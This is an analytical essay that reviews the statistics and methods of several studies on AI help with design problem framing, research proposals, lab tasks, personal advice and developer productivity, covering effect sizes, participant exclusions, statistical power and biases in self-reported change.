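If the two averages were exactly equal, the true effect of AI could still be anything from a loss of 0.28 standard deviations to a gain of 0.28. A gain of that size would move a designer from the middle of the unaided group to above about 61% of it. Researchers would call this a small effect, but it might be worth the price of a chatbot subscription to a design firm.

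The averages may still have differed. In their text, Shin and colleagues don't say how large the difference in quality was, only that every p-value was above 0.05. AI users could have scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without the result reaching significance. The interval around that difference would run from just below zero to about 0.55, which includes what researchers conventionally call a medium effect. Readers need the size of the difference and its interval to know which benefits the experiment rules out.

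When planning their study, Shin and colleagues calculated that 220 people would give a 95% chance of detecting a medium effect. The uneven groups reduced this chance slightly, because groups of 62 and 218 provide about as much information as 193 people split evenly. The study would therefore probably have detected a medium effect, but the researchers did not design it to detect a small one.

Disagreement between the experts could also have hidden a benefit. Suppose half the variation in scores came from real differences between frames and the rest came from the experts' tastes and mistakes. A true gain of 0.4 standard deviations would then appear as 0.28. Shin and colleagues don't report how far the experts agreed, so readers can't tell how serious this problem is.

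To show that a tool has no worthwhile benefit, researchers can decide in advance on the smallest benefit that would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. If Shin and colleagues had set that limit at 0.3 standard deviations, an observed difference of exactly zero would only just have passed this test.

The same caution applies to their conclusion that using AI doesn't reduce designers' sense of being in control, because it also rests on a non-significant difference. One participant in the structured group felt there had been "no point in my trying to solve the problem at all", and the experiment can't exclude a small effect of this kind on the average designer.

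Even a precise estimate of zero effect would apply only to the model tested. Shin and colleagues chose GPT-4o in August 2024 as the best publicly available model, and much stronger ones have since replaced it. A newer model might make fewer unoriginal suggestions, the most common complaint, but only a new experiment could show whether that would lead to better problem frames.

### The 176 people left out

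Shin and colleagues removed 176 (39%) of the 456 people they recruited. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, wrote frames in the wrong format or spent less than ten minutes on the task. They also excluded people in the AI groups who didn't use the AI.

Random assignment makes groups similar on average in skill, diligence and everything else. Removing participants afterwards can make the groups differ, especially if the exclusion rule applies to only some of them. Suppose the people who ignored the AI were confident designers who already had a good idea. Removing them would lower the AI groups' average, while equally confident designers would remain in the group working alone. If they were instead people who made little effort, removing them would make the AI look better than it was.

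The ten-minute rule could also have affected the groups differently. A person working alone who finishes in eight minutes probably hasn't tried very hard, but someone with AI help might produce a good frame in that time. Among those who remained, people working alone averaged 23 minutes, and the AI groups averaged between 21 and 28. These figures can't show how often AI made the work very quick, because the rule removed everyone who finished in under ten minutes.

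Shin and colleagues don't say how many people each group lost. If each group began with 114 people, a quarter of the 456, the structured group kept 77%, the direct group 63%, the group working alone 54% and the free-form group 51%. Differences this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The structured group may have kept the most because its many steps made it hard to finish in under ten minutes.

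A common safeguard is to analyse all participants in the groups they were assigned to, including those who ignored the AI, and to publish that result beside the filtered one. The unfiltered comparison would show what happens when a firm gives its designers an AI tool that some of them won't use. If both analyses gave similar results, the exclusions would be much less of a concern.

The experiment also took place online, so the designers working alone could have opened a chatbot in another window. If many did, both groups were using AI to some extent, and the experiment would have underestimated any effect.

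### Did AI widen the gap between experts and novices?

Shin and colleagues also concluded that AI widened the gap between more and less competent designers. They measured competence with a five-question multiple-choice quiz. They classed the 79 people with at least three correct answers as experts and the other 201 as novices, a cut-off they chose after seeing how the scores were distributed.

Shin and colleagues call the two groups "experienced" and "inexperienced" in their abstract, but the figures in their appendix don't support those labels. The novices had worked in design for an average of 7.9 years and the experts for 7.2. Two of the quiz's five questions asked for the *incorrect* or *unimportant* options, so it may partly have measured careful reading. Careful readers might well write better frames with or without AI.

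Among AI users, the experts' frames scored about 13% higher for novelty than the novices', a significant difference (p = 0.01). Among people working alone, the difference was not significant. Shin and colleagues took this contrast as evidence that AI widened the gap.

However, only 18 experts and 44 novices worked alone, compared with 61 and 157 who used AI. Judging by the test result, the gap between experts and novices among AI users was roughly 0.4 standard deviations. If the gap had been the same among people working alone, a group that small would have produced a significant result only about three times in ten. The published pattern is therefore what one would usually expect even if AI had no effect on the gap.

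Testing the claim would require comparing the gap between experts and novices among AI users with the same gap among people working alone. Shin and colleagues report no such test. With these numbers, the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of error of about 0.6 standard deviations. It would have been significant only if, among people working alone, novices had outscored experts by about 0.2.

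The claim that novices felt less in control when working with AI has the same weakness. Shin and colleagues compared novices with experts among the AI users (p = 0.04), not novices using AI with novices working alone. They also compared the two groups on usefulness, ownership, helpfulness and effort, and found no significant differences. With this many comparisons, one result at p = 0.04 is weak evidence.

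AI may still have widened the gap between novices and experts. Shin and colleagues suggest that novices accept the AI's first ideas while experts select and improve them. This is plausible, but they also cite a story-writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which less creative writers gained the most from AI ideas. A study would need more participants working alone, including enough experts, to show which pattern applies to reframing.

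### More topics, less confidence

Each participant's favourite frame can show whether AI improved the best idea, but not whether it widened the range of ideas. Xu, Konnova and colleagues (2025) studied that range in *Productive vs. Reflective*, working with 47 students, most of them new to design, on everyday problems such as keeping up with coursework.

The students used an exercise called the Five Whys, in which people ask why a problem occurs, then why that cause occurs, and so on. Sixteen did the exercise without AI. In the co-led group, another 16 answered questions that GPT-4 asked. In the AI-led group, the remaining 15 reviewed questions and answers that GPT-4 had written. Everyone then rewrote the problem statement, proposed a solution, compared it with competing ones and revised it.

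Both AI groups covered more topics in their new problem statements than the students without AI. The co-led group covered about 1.4 more and the AI-led group about 1.5 more, though with so few students the true differences could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.7. The AI-led group's final solutions also covered more topics than those of the other two groups.

But the AI-led students rated their own first solutions as less creative than the other students rated theirs, and reported less thinking and decision-making. One said, "I don't think I did much independent thinking." The co-led students seem to have gained the wider range of topics without this loss of confidence, although they rated their final solutions as less competitive with existing products.

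Xu and colleagues counted any new concept that wasn't a rewording, then grouped the concepts into topics. This is close to Ding and colleagues' measure of adding and has the same limitation. A student who copied three causes from GPT-4 would score higher than one who found the single cause that mattered. Having more topics can even hinder students. One AI-led student described how hard it was to find a solution that dealt with so many causes.

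The experiment doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues' result, because AI can add topics to a problem statement without making it more novel or useful. Xu and colleagues had no independent experts rate the students' work, so it is unclear whether the AI-led students were right to think less of their solutions.

The AI changed the direction of some students' work, though not necessarily for the better. The researchers' prompt led GPT-4 to suggest only technology companies as competitors, and some students who had begun with social solutions then switched to apps and companies. These students could truthfully say that the AI had changed their thinking, but a limitation of the prompt caused the change.

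### Problem-finding without an experiment

In management research, problem-finding means discovering and defining a problem before trying to solve it. In *When Humans and Large Language Models Collaborate, Problem-Finding Illuminates*, Sabbah and Li (2025) argue that people often settle for the first acceptable definition of a problem, and that language models can help by scanning more information and suggesting alternatives. They propose a procedure in which people and a model take turns at each step. They ran no experiment, but illustrate the procedure with two examples that they acknowledge are anecdotal.

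In one example, an invented company's productivity app is losing users. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote ten pieces of customer feedback and identified three problems in them, including a cluttered screen and poor integration with other software. It later invented 30 customers and simulated their reactions to two framings of the company's problem. The simulated customers preferred the framing about integration.

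The example explains the procedure clearly, but it can't show that the chosen frame was right. The same model wrote the complaints, suggested the frames and played the customers who judged them. Real customers might have left because a rival's app was cheaper, and the exercise couldn't have revealed this.

The other example is more informative because it uses Dorst's real case of Kings Cross, the Sydney nightlife district that designers imagined as a music festival. Sabbah and Li described the violence there to o3-mini and asked for new perspectives. It offered, in turn, "complex urban dynamics", "socio-environmental interactions", a view based on media stories and politics, and a "dynamic urban laboratory". It treated the problem as managing an event only after they told it to think of the district as a music festival.

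Most of the model's own suggestions sound like new frames but do little to suggest solutions. The festival comparison leads directly to things a city could provide, such as toilets and late transport, while "complex urban dynamics" leads to nothing in particular. A coder who only checked whether the wording had changed might count all of these answers as reframings, but a designer would find most of them useless.

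Sabbah and Li conclude that people and models need to work together, and they predict that this will produce more creative solutions and improve companies' performance. One series of prompts about one case is too little evidence to support that prediction. It also can't show that o3-mini was generally bad at reframing, since other prompts might have produced better ideas. Sabbah and Li recommend comparing people working with and without AI, which Shin and colleagues did.

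### Research proposals written with AI

Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, made a similar comparison with student researchers. Thirty-five teams each wrote a one-page research proposal and revised it a week later. Some teams worked with AI and the others consisted only of people. Human reviewers scored all 70 proposals from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for five separate qualities, such as novelty and feasibility.

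The reviewers rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher on average for overall quality, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.40. The top of that interval is about 0.7 standard deviations. The study therefore provides no clear evidence that AI helped, but it could easily have missed a substantial benefit or harm. It is much less precise than Shin and colleagues' experiment.

A bigger problem is that the two kinds of team mostly worked on different questions. Only one of the study's 20 research questions had proposals from both. The questions varied widely, from predicting house prices to tagging parts of speech in endangered languages. If the AI teams happened to get harder questions, their scores would hide a real benefit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference can't be attributed to AI alone.

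The effect of revision is easier to interpret because each team is compared with itself on the same question. Revised proposals scored 0.18 points higher on average, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.30. The improvement did not differ significantly between teams with and without AI.

Chen and colleagues also surveyed the participants about generative AI before and after the study. Among those in the AI teams, the average helpfulness rating rose from 3.25 to 3.57 out of 5. But people reported a smaller gain in speed than they had expected, and slightly less confidence about using AI in their research.

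The rise in helpfulness ratings is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Only 19 participants were known to be in AI teams, and partly different groups answered the two surveys. Suppose 18 people had answered the first survey with an average rating of 3.25, and three of them, who averaged 1.67, had skipped the second. The average would have risen to 3.57 even if the other 15 had given the same answers both times.

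The question also changed between the surveys. Before the study, people said how helpful they expected AI to be for six research tasks, including writing and summarising earlier work, and afterwards they said how helpful they found it. Neither answer is a rating of a particular output made during use. Many participants in human-only teams also completed the surveys and could have served as a comparison, but Chen and colleagues analysed only the AI teams' answers.

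Chen and colleagues also had AI models score the proposals. The model whose scores were closest to the human reviewers' was GPT-4.1, released by OpenAI in 2025. Across all six ratings, it gave AI-assisted proposals an average of 3.90 and the others 3.76. The human reviewers gave both groups the same average, 3.61. A researcher who had used only the AI judge would have concluded that AI help improved the proposals.

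The evidence that the AI judge favours AI-assisted work is suggestive but not strong. GPT-4.1's preference was significant (p = 0.036), but this calculation treats the first and revised versions of a proposal as independent. If the two versions usually received similar scores, there were closer to 35 separate results than 70, and the p-value could be as high as about 0.14. Chen and colleagues also ran the more relevant test of whether GPT-4.1 favoured AI-assisted proposals more than the human reviewers did, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Another version of this test analysed all six ratings separately and gave p = 0.011, but six ratings of the same page are also far from independent.

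The different research questions could also explain part of this result. GPT-4.1's scores differed most from the human reviewers' on how broadly an idea could apply. GPT-4.1 scored AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher on this, while people scored them 0.16 points lower. How broadly an idea applies depends heavily on the research question. A method for reducing language models' errors, for example, will usually have more uses than one for predicting house prices. GPT-4.1 may therefore have given the AI teams higher scores because of their questions rather than their use of AI. Assigning every question to teams with and without AI would have separated the two explanations and made the human reviewers' comparison more trustworthy.

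## A study of seven researchers: asking people whether an answer made them rethink

Sood and colleagues asked seven research students whether AI answers had made them rethink their research questions. Five said the best answers had done so to some extent. Asking is the obvious way to find this out. Researchers who are still deciding what to study may only want an answer that makes them look at the problem differently, and they don't yet have proposals for reviewers to score, as Chen and colleagues' student teams did.

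### Twenty-seven answers for each student

The students came from fields including statistics, psychology and biomedical engineering. Three studied human–computer interaction, creative AI, or design and AI, so they were closer to the study's subject than most researchers are.

In the first session, of at least two hours, each student took notes on papers they had already read and then wrote three open questions from their own research. Sood and colleagues wanted the notes because reframing a problem requires knowing its background, which a language model would otherwise lack.

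They then had GPT-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, answer each question in three ways:

- In the *direct* strategy, the model saw only the question and the student's research interest.
- In the *notes* strategy, it also saw the student's notes and summaries of the papers.
- In the *structured* strategy, it saw the same notes and summaries but worked through four of Dorst's nine steps, one at a time, ending with the creation of a frame.

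Each strategy produced three answers per question, which made 27 answers for each student.

In the second session, students read the answers to each question in random order and sorted them into "interesting" and "useless" based on their first reaction. Each student had to end up with exactly nine interesting answers. They then ranked these by comparing all 36 pairs and filled in a questionnaire about their top three.

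Calling an answer interesting is a predicted rating, because the student hasn't used the answer yet. But the students were predicting what would help themselves, which Ding and colleagues suspected people might do better than predicting what would help others. Sood and colleagues chose interest because they thought nobody engages with a dull answer deeply enough to change their mind. Interest is therefore a sensible first filter, though a student can find an answer interesting without changing their mind.

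The students' reasons for rejecting answers show why it helped to have them as judges. One student had used "M-creativity" to mean a model's creativity, but the AI's answer used it to mean meta-creativity, a mistake an outside rater would probably have missed. Other answers assumed knowledge that nobody had, included figures without references, or didn't address the question.

### Seven statements about the three best answers

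For each of their top three answers, students rated their agreement with seven statements on a seven-point scale. Sood and colleagues looked at which ratings rose and fell together and identified two kinds of interesting answer. *Reinforcing* answers support the way a student already thinks, and *reorienting* answers suggest a new direction.

| Statement, paraphrased | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| It taught me something new about my problem | Reorienting |
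| It challenges how I have been thinking | Reorienting |
| It linked my problem to something I had not considered | Reorienting |
| It surprised me | Closer to reorienting |
| It cleared up something I was unsure about | Reinforcing |
| It made me feel I was on the right track | Reinforcing |
| It made me think more deeply | Closer to reinforcing |

The psychology student said the reinforcing kind of answer helped to "crystallise" ideas that had been hard to put into words. An engineering student's reorienting answer proposed replacing petroleum coke with bio-char and using a plasma furnace run on renewable electricity. The statistics student's reorienting answer suggested the concentration index, a measure the student hadn't thought of using.

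Reorienting isn't quite the same as reframing, because only the statement about challenging one's thinking comes close to measuring whether the student rejected part of the original problem. A student could agree that an answer taught them something and made a new connection even if it only elaborated on the original problem. For example, the concentration index could be a useful addition to a project whose question doesn't change.

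Participants meant different things by surprise. The biomedical engineering student was surprised by an idea that was missing from the literature but had come up in a recent conversation with medical students, so the surprise felt like confirmation. For the psychology student, surprise meant starting to doubt something they had thought they understood. Both students could give the statement a 7. Sood and colleagues sensibly suggest asking about the source of the surprise instead.

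### What students can report on the spot

The seven statements record whether an answer seemed new, clear or challenging at the time. Only the student can supply this information, and it is useful to anyone designing a tool that researchers will want to keep using. But a feeling of challenge can fade by the next day. A wrong answer can also feel challenging, for example when it confidently makes a false claim about the student's own field.

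The statements can't show whether the research question later changed or whether the new version was better. Sood and colleagues acknowledge this and propose following students over time to see whether they use any of the answers.

The students had written down their three questions before seeing any answers, so the researchers could also have run an easier check by asking them to rewrite the questions at the end of the second session and again a month later. Coders could then have marked what each student added or rejected, and supervisors could have judged the old and new versions without knowing which was which.

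Even a rewritten question wouldn't prove that the AI had caused the change. The students had just spent over an hour taking notes on their own reading, and two of them said that working this way would help with their theses. Some might have rethought their questions after taking notes alone. Like the analogy experiment, this study had no control condition to show how many.

### Moving standards and faulty memories

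Researchers often try to measure change by asking people to rate themselves before and after an experience, but the experience can change the standard they use. Howard (1980) described this problem in *Response-Shift Bias* and warned that it can spoil even a properly randomised experiment.

Suppose a student rates their understanding of a problem as 6 out of 7 in the morning. An AI answer mentions a body of research they had never heard of. They spend the day reading it, and in the evening they rate their understanding as 4. Their rating falls even though they understand the problem better, because they now have a better idea of how much there is to understand.

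Howard suggested fixing this by asking for the "before" rating afterwards. In the evening, the student might say that their understanding that morning had really been a 2. The day's reading then counts as a gain of two points, whereas the original ratings showed a loss of two. According to Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011), this method may be more valid when people didn't know enough at the start to rate themselves sensibly. *Back to the future* (2020), a review of the method, treats shifting standards as an established problem that arises in some situations.

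However, the remedy relies on memory. *Measuring Change in Quality of Life*, which deals with patients' ratings of their health, explains that patients' understanding of the scale can change between ratings made before and after treatment, but that collecting ratings only afterwards can introduce errors of recall.

In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) tested how well people recall their earlier beliefs. They asked students to rate, on a nine-point scale, how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, 128 of them read a one-sided article on spanking, rated their belief again and tried to recall their original rating. Students whose article contradicted their view had moved 1.79 points on average, but the original rating they recalled was only 0.44 points from their new one, about a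 quarter of the actual change. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same result.

Forgetting over several weeks explains some of this, but not all of it, because students who had read an article that agreed with them recalled their original ratings more accurately. People seem to work out what they used to think partly from what they think now. The students in Sood and colleagues' study had to look back over only hours or days, which should make the problem smaller. If it did affect them, they would report too little rethinking.

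Other evidence suggests that people report more change in their opinions than actually occurred. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2020) studied survey questions about whether news had changed a person's opinion. They told Americans about a little-known Republican politician accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In an experiment where only some people read about the accusation, it had almost no effect on Democrats' support, presumably because few would have backed him anyway, but it lowered Republicans' support by two points on a seven-point scale.

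Graham and Coppock argue that people use a question about change to express their overall opinion. When people were asked directly about change, their answers gave the wrong direction of effect in 12 of 20 comparisons with experiments. When the researchers instead asked people for their current opinion and then what it would have been without the news, the direction was wrong only three times.

Research students have less reason than party supporters to take sides, but a student who likes an answer may similarly agree that it "made me think more deeply" as a way of saying that it was good. This risk is greater because students rated only their three favourites. The researchers could have reduced it by first asking how good each answer was, so that students could express their approval there. Graham and Coppock found that asking for people's opinion first cut reports of change by 10 percentage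 points.

The wording also made agreement easy, because every statement described the answer as having some effect. When the polling company YouGov tested opposing statements about whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, net support for leaving differed by 37 points depending on which statement people saw. YouGov's statements included arguments for each side, so they probably influenced people more than Sood and colleagues' did. It would have been more neutral to ask whether an answer had changed the student's view of the problem or left it much the same.

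Politeness also inflates reports of change. In *"Yours is better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) asked 450 people in Bangalore which of two pieces of technology they preferred. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the one they thought the interviewer had developed, even when the two were identical. When the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator, they were five times as likely to prefer it.

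In Sood and colleagues' study, the researcher who built the software also ran the sessions and asked students aloud whether any answer had made them rethink their question. Even with a fellow research student, it is easier to say "yes, to some extent" than "no", so politeness could have raised the count of five out of seven. Politeness is much less likely to explain why students preferred one strategy to another, because the answers appeared in random order.

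### A similar question with a control group

A control group can show how much such reports depend on what people have just done. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) included one in an experiment on AI-assisted writing with 214 people. Participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake. For example, the plan for the minutes left out the follow-up actions.

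Before giving feedback on each draft, one group answered questions about what the plan took for granted. Another considered what would happen if the plan's most important step failed, and a third did both. The control group just clicked "Proceed".

At the end, everyone rated several statements from 1 to 5, including one that the questions they had seen before the feedback stage encouraged them to think critically about the plan and draft. The control group had seen only two brief questions by then, about whether they understood the plan and how ready the work was. Its average rating for this statement was the lowest, but the differences between groups were far from significant (p = 0.61).

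People who had done no special exercise gave ratings much like those of people who had done two, although with only 45 to 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Without the control group, a reader might have taken the other groups' ratings as evidence that the exercises worked.

Some of the statements were also hard to answer. One covered both whether the questions had improved the person's understanding and whether they had improved their sense of agency, so someone who understood more but felt no more in control could not answer accurately. Sood and colleagues' statements mostly avoid this problem because each covers only one thing.

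People's descriptions of their own thinking didn't match the exercises very well either. Ghosh and colleagues designed the questions about assumptions to make people analyse arguments, and the "what if" questions to make them test hypotheses. In written comments, the group that examined assumptions most often described testing hypotheses, while the "what if" group most often described analysing arguments. The difference between the groups wasn't significant, but the comments give little reason to trust people's descriptions of how they were thinking.

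Ghosh and colleagues also asked people to rate each draft's readiness before and after the exercise. The two ratings were only minutes apart, so memory was hardly an issue. People who examined assumptions changed their rating more often than the control group (p = 0.03), but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for individual traits and repeated answers.

Someone might change a rating because they spotted a mistake, because they lost faith in a good draft, or because the exercise changed their idea of what "ready" means. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that revised opinions alone do not show that an exercise works.

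They therefore checked people's written feedback against the deliberate mistakes. The group that examined assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group. People who did both exercises gave the highest helpfulness ratings but were not clearly better than anyone else at catching mistakes.

An adjusted analysis in the appendix appears to contradict the main result. It puts the assumptions group last for accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group. But it also reverses which tasks people found harder, so it most likely counted wrong answers as right and right answers as wrong. If so, the two analyses agree, but the researchers need to confirm the error.

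### Five out of seven

The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable for very small samples. For five out of seven, or 71%, it gives a range from 38% to 105%, even though a proportion can't exceed 100%.

An *exact interval* avoids this by calculating directly from the probability of each possible count. Its lower end is the true share at which five or more people out of seven would say yes only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the share at which five or fewer would say yes 2.5% of the time. For five out of seven, the exact 95% interval runs from about 29% to 96%.

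The result is therefore compatible with anything from fewer than a third of similar students rethinking their questions to nearly all of them doing so. Even if all seven had said yes, the lower end of the interval would have been 59%. These figures also assume that the seven were a random sample of some larger group, but they were volunteers who responded to posters, social media and direct approaches.

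### What the quota of nine hides

The comparison between the three strategies looks more promising:

| | Direct | Notes | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers produced | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Answers kept as interesting | 17 | 17 | 29 |
| Places in students' top three | 7 | 3 | 11 |

Sood and colleagues report the kept answers as shares of 189, the total for all three strategies. Each strategy produced 63 answers, which means students kept 46% of the structured answers and 27% of the answers from each of the other two strategies.

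Every student had to keep nine of 27 answers, however good or bad the answers were, so these percentages don't show how many were interesting. Six of the seven students first marked more than nine and had to cut some. The seventh, a design researcher, found only five interesting and relaxed their standard to reach nine.

A quota also means that one strategy can gain only if another loses. If the researchers had replaced the notes strategy with one that produced gibberish, the structured and direct strategies would both have scored higher without improving. The quota's one advantage is that a student who likes everything can't outweigh the others.

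If the strategies were equally good, each would be expected to get 21 of the 63 kept answers and 7 of the 21 top places. A chi-square test measures how far the actual counts depart from this. It adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

Kept answers: (8² + 4² + 4²) / 21 = 4.57

Top places: (4² + 0² + 4²) / 7 = 4.57

The two results happen to be identical. Both have a p-value of about 0.10, which means chance would produce counts at least this uneven about one time in ten.

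This simple test ignores that each strategy supplied only nine answers to each student, which limits how lopsided the counts could become by chance. Allowing for this lowers the p-value to about 0.04 for the kept answers and 0.08 for the top places. The test also ignores that a student's choices depend on one another. For instance, the biomedical engineering student disliked jargon, and the structured and notes answers contained more of it. One student's taste can therefore affect several choices at once, which makes uneven counts more likely and both p-values too low.

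Counting each student once avoids that problem. Six of the seven kept more structured answers than answers of either other kind. If each strategy had a one-in-three chance of being a student's favourite, the probability of six or more students favouring the structured one would be:

7 × (1/3)⁶ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁷ = 15/2187, or about 0.007

It would have been just as striking if six students had favoured one of the other strategies, so it is fairer to multiply the probability by three, which gives about 0.02. The true probability is lower, because some students would have had no single favourite. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the first round of sorting.

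In the top three, only four of the seven students favoured the structured strategy. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.17, or about 0.52 after multiplying by three. Ties matter more here because a student can easily give each strategy one of the three places. Allowing for ties lowers the 0.52 to about 0.21, which is still unremarkable.

The structured strategy's share still rose slightly, from 46% of the kept answers to 52% of the top three. A few students with strong preferences can raise a strategy's share even when fewer people favour it.

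For these students and this model, the structured strategy probably produced more answers that seemed interesting on a first reading. It is unclear whether it also produced more of the very best answers. The study can't show that the strategy led to better research questions, and the experiment with 280 designers found no clear improvement when GPT-4o worked through all nine of Dorst's steps.

It is also unclear why the structured strategy did better. Sood and colleagues conclude that how a model processes the notes matters more than having them, because the notes strategy used the same material and did worse. But the structured strategy also ran the model four times for each answer, while the others ran it once. Four rounds of ordinary drafting and revision might have worked just as well. Presentation had some influence too, since two students said they looked for bullet points.

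### Twenty-one correlations from 21 answers

The evidence for the two kinds of answer is weaker. Seven students each rated three answers, giving 21 sets of ratings. The seven statements can be paired in 21 ways, so the study has as many correlations as sets of ratings. Even if none of the statements were related, we would expect about one correlation to look significant at the usual 5% level.

Each correlation is also very imprecise. With 21 independent answers, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.77. But three answers from the same student aren't independent, because some people give high marks to everything. That habit alone would make all the ratings rise and fall together. In the worst case, the data would carry no more information than seven independent answers, and the interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.91.

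Sood and colleagues grouped the statements using agglomerative clustering, which starts with each statement on its own and repeatedly joins the most similar ones. This method always produces groups, even from random numbers, so finding groups is no evidence that they are real. A better test would be whether the same groups appeared with new students.

Choosing only the top three answers may even have created part of the pattern in which surprising answers tended not to make students feel they were on the right track. Suppose that whether an answer is reassuring is unrelated to whether it is new, and that students rank an answer highly if it is strong in either respect. An answer in the top three that isn't new must then be reassuring. Among the top three, the two qualities would therefore seem to be opposites, even though they are unrelated across all 27 answers.

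The students' own comments are a better reason to take the distinction seriously. Having an idea crystallised is plainly different from meeting an unfamiliar measure, though an answer can provide both, as the creative AI student said of their favourites. To find out whether most answers fall into one group or the other, researchers could ask more students to rate a random selection of answers, including some they had called useless.

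## Ratings compared with what was measured later

The seven students rated AI answers before doing anything with them, so nobody could check the ratings against later results. Four larger studies, covering laboratory work, personal advice, software and research ideas, recorded both a judgement and a later result. As with the problem frames and research proposals that experts graded, people's opinion of the AI often did not match what it had achieved.

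### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, participants came in for four hours a day and worked alone on five practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Staff checked samples against fixed criteria without knowing which group they came from, so their opinions of AI could not influence the checks.

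Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. With so few successes, the completion rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

In the second week and again in the last, the researchers also asked people who had AI how much it was helping them, and people who didn't have it how much it would have helped. Over the eight weeks, ratings of AI's helpfulness fell among those using it and rose among those without it.

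Hong and colleagues think the users had run into the limits of AI itself, rather than just finding the work hard, because both groups reported similar frustration, effort and performance on a standard workload questionnaire. But the similar frustration could also have a simpler explanation. The tasks may have been equally hard for everyone, and people could blame the AI if they had it or its absence if they didn't. Neither group had tried the work both with and without AI.

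The users' disappointment also doesn't prove that AI was unhelpful. On one of the core tasks, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of people without it, although the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 29 points. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Someone who completed most of the steps and then failed would probably be disappointed with the AI, even if they would have given up much earlier without it.

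The main objection to the trial is that it was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They acknowledge this and respond with an analysis that combines all five tasks, which estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large benefit unlikely, but the researchers devised the analysis after the trial, and the range is still consistent with AI providing no benefit.

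In the final survey, both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any single AI model. This rating is more informative than an answer to a general question about AI because people were comparing resources they had used for the same work. But the AI group could split its answers among several companies' models, while YouTube had no comparable alternative.

### Advice that people followed

Advice about a career or a relationship has no pass-or-fail test like those for laboratory samples. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute followed up 2,302 people who had each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to the model about hobbies and interests.

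Participants answered questions about their well-being before the conversation, immediately after it, and two to three weeks later. In the second survey, they also rated the advice and said whether they intended to follow it. About 95% returned for the last survey, where they also reported whether they had followed the advice and whether it had made them feel better.

| | Personal advice | Hobbies |
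|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated "made you feel better" than non-followers, on a 5-point scale | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| How much more followers' well-being score had improved than non-followers' after 2–3 weeks | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The first column alone is not enough to show that the content of the chatbot's advice helped people. Three quarters of people followed the advice, and those who did felt better and said the advice was the reason. But people who followed a chatbot's suggestions about their hobbies also felt better and gave the suggestions as the reason. Perhaps acting on any suggestion does people good. Or people who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway.

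Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety and other aspects of well-being into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed hobbies (interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). After two to three weeks, the gap had shrunk to 0.02 (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so even the first gap was small.

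In each group, roughly 6% to 8% of people moved from below to above the threshold for probable depression or anxiety between the first survey and the last. Without the control group, critics could have blamed the advice for these changes.

Some early ratings predicted what people later reported doing. Those who said they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report having followed it, and those who found it surprising were slightly more likely. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not improve the prediction once the analysis took intention into account. That doesn't make them irrelevant, because people who value advice more will usually also intend to follow it. These results rely on people's own reports, and someone who said they would follow the advice may not like to admit that they didn't.

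The control group also talked to a friendly chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to AI is better than not talking to it. Luettgau and colleagues chose this control to separate the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of having a pleasant conversation. They also report that well-being had returned roughly to its starting level by the last survey. This gives little sign of a lasting benefit from either conversation, but testing this would require a third group that had no conversation.

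A broad well-being score may also miss the benefits of specific advice. Someone who rewrote their CV on the chatbot's suggestion might get more interviews without being any less anxious three weeks later. The trial is good evidence that one conversation with GPT-4o about a problem doesn't make people noticeably happier than one about hobbies does, but much weaker evidence that the advice was useless.

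### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can misjudge AI's effect even on how long a task takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do. The 16 software developers in the trial had contributed for an average of five years to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve.

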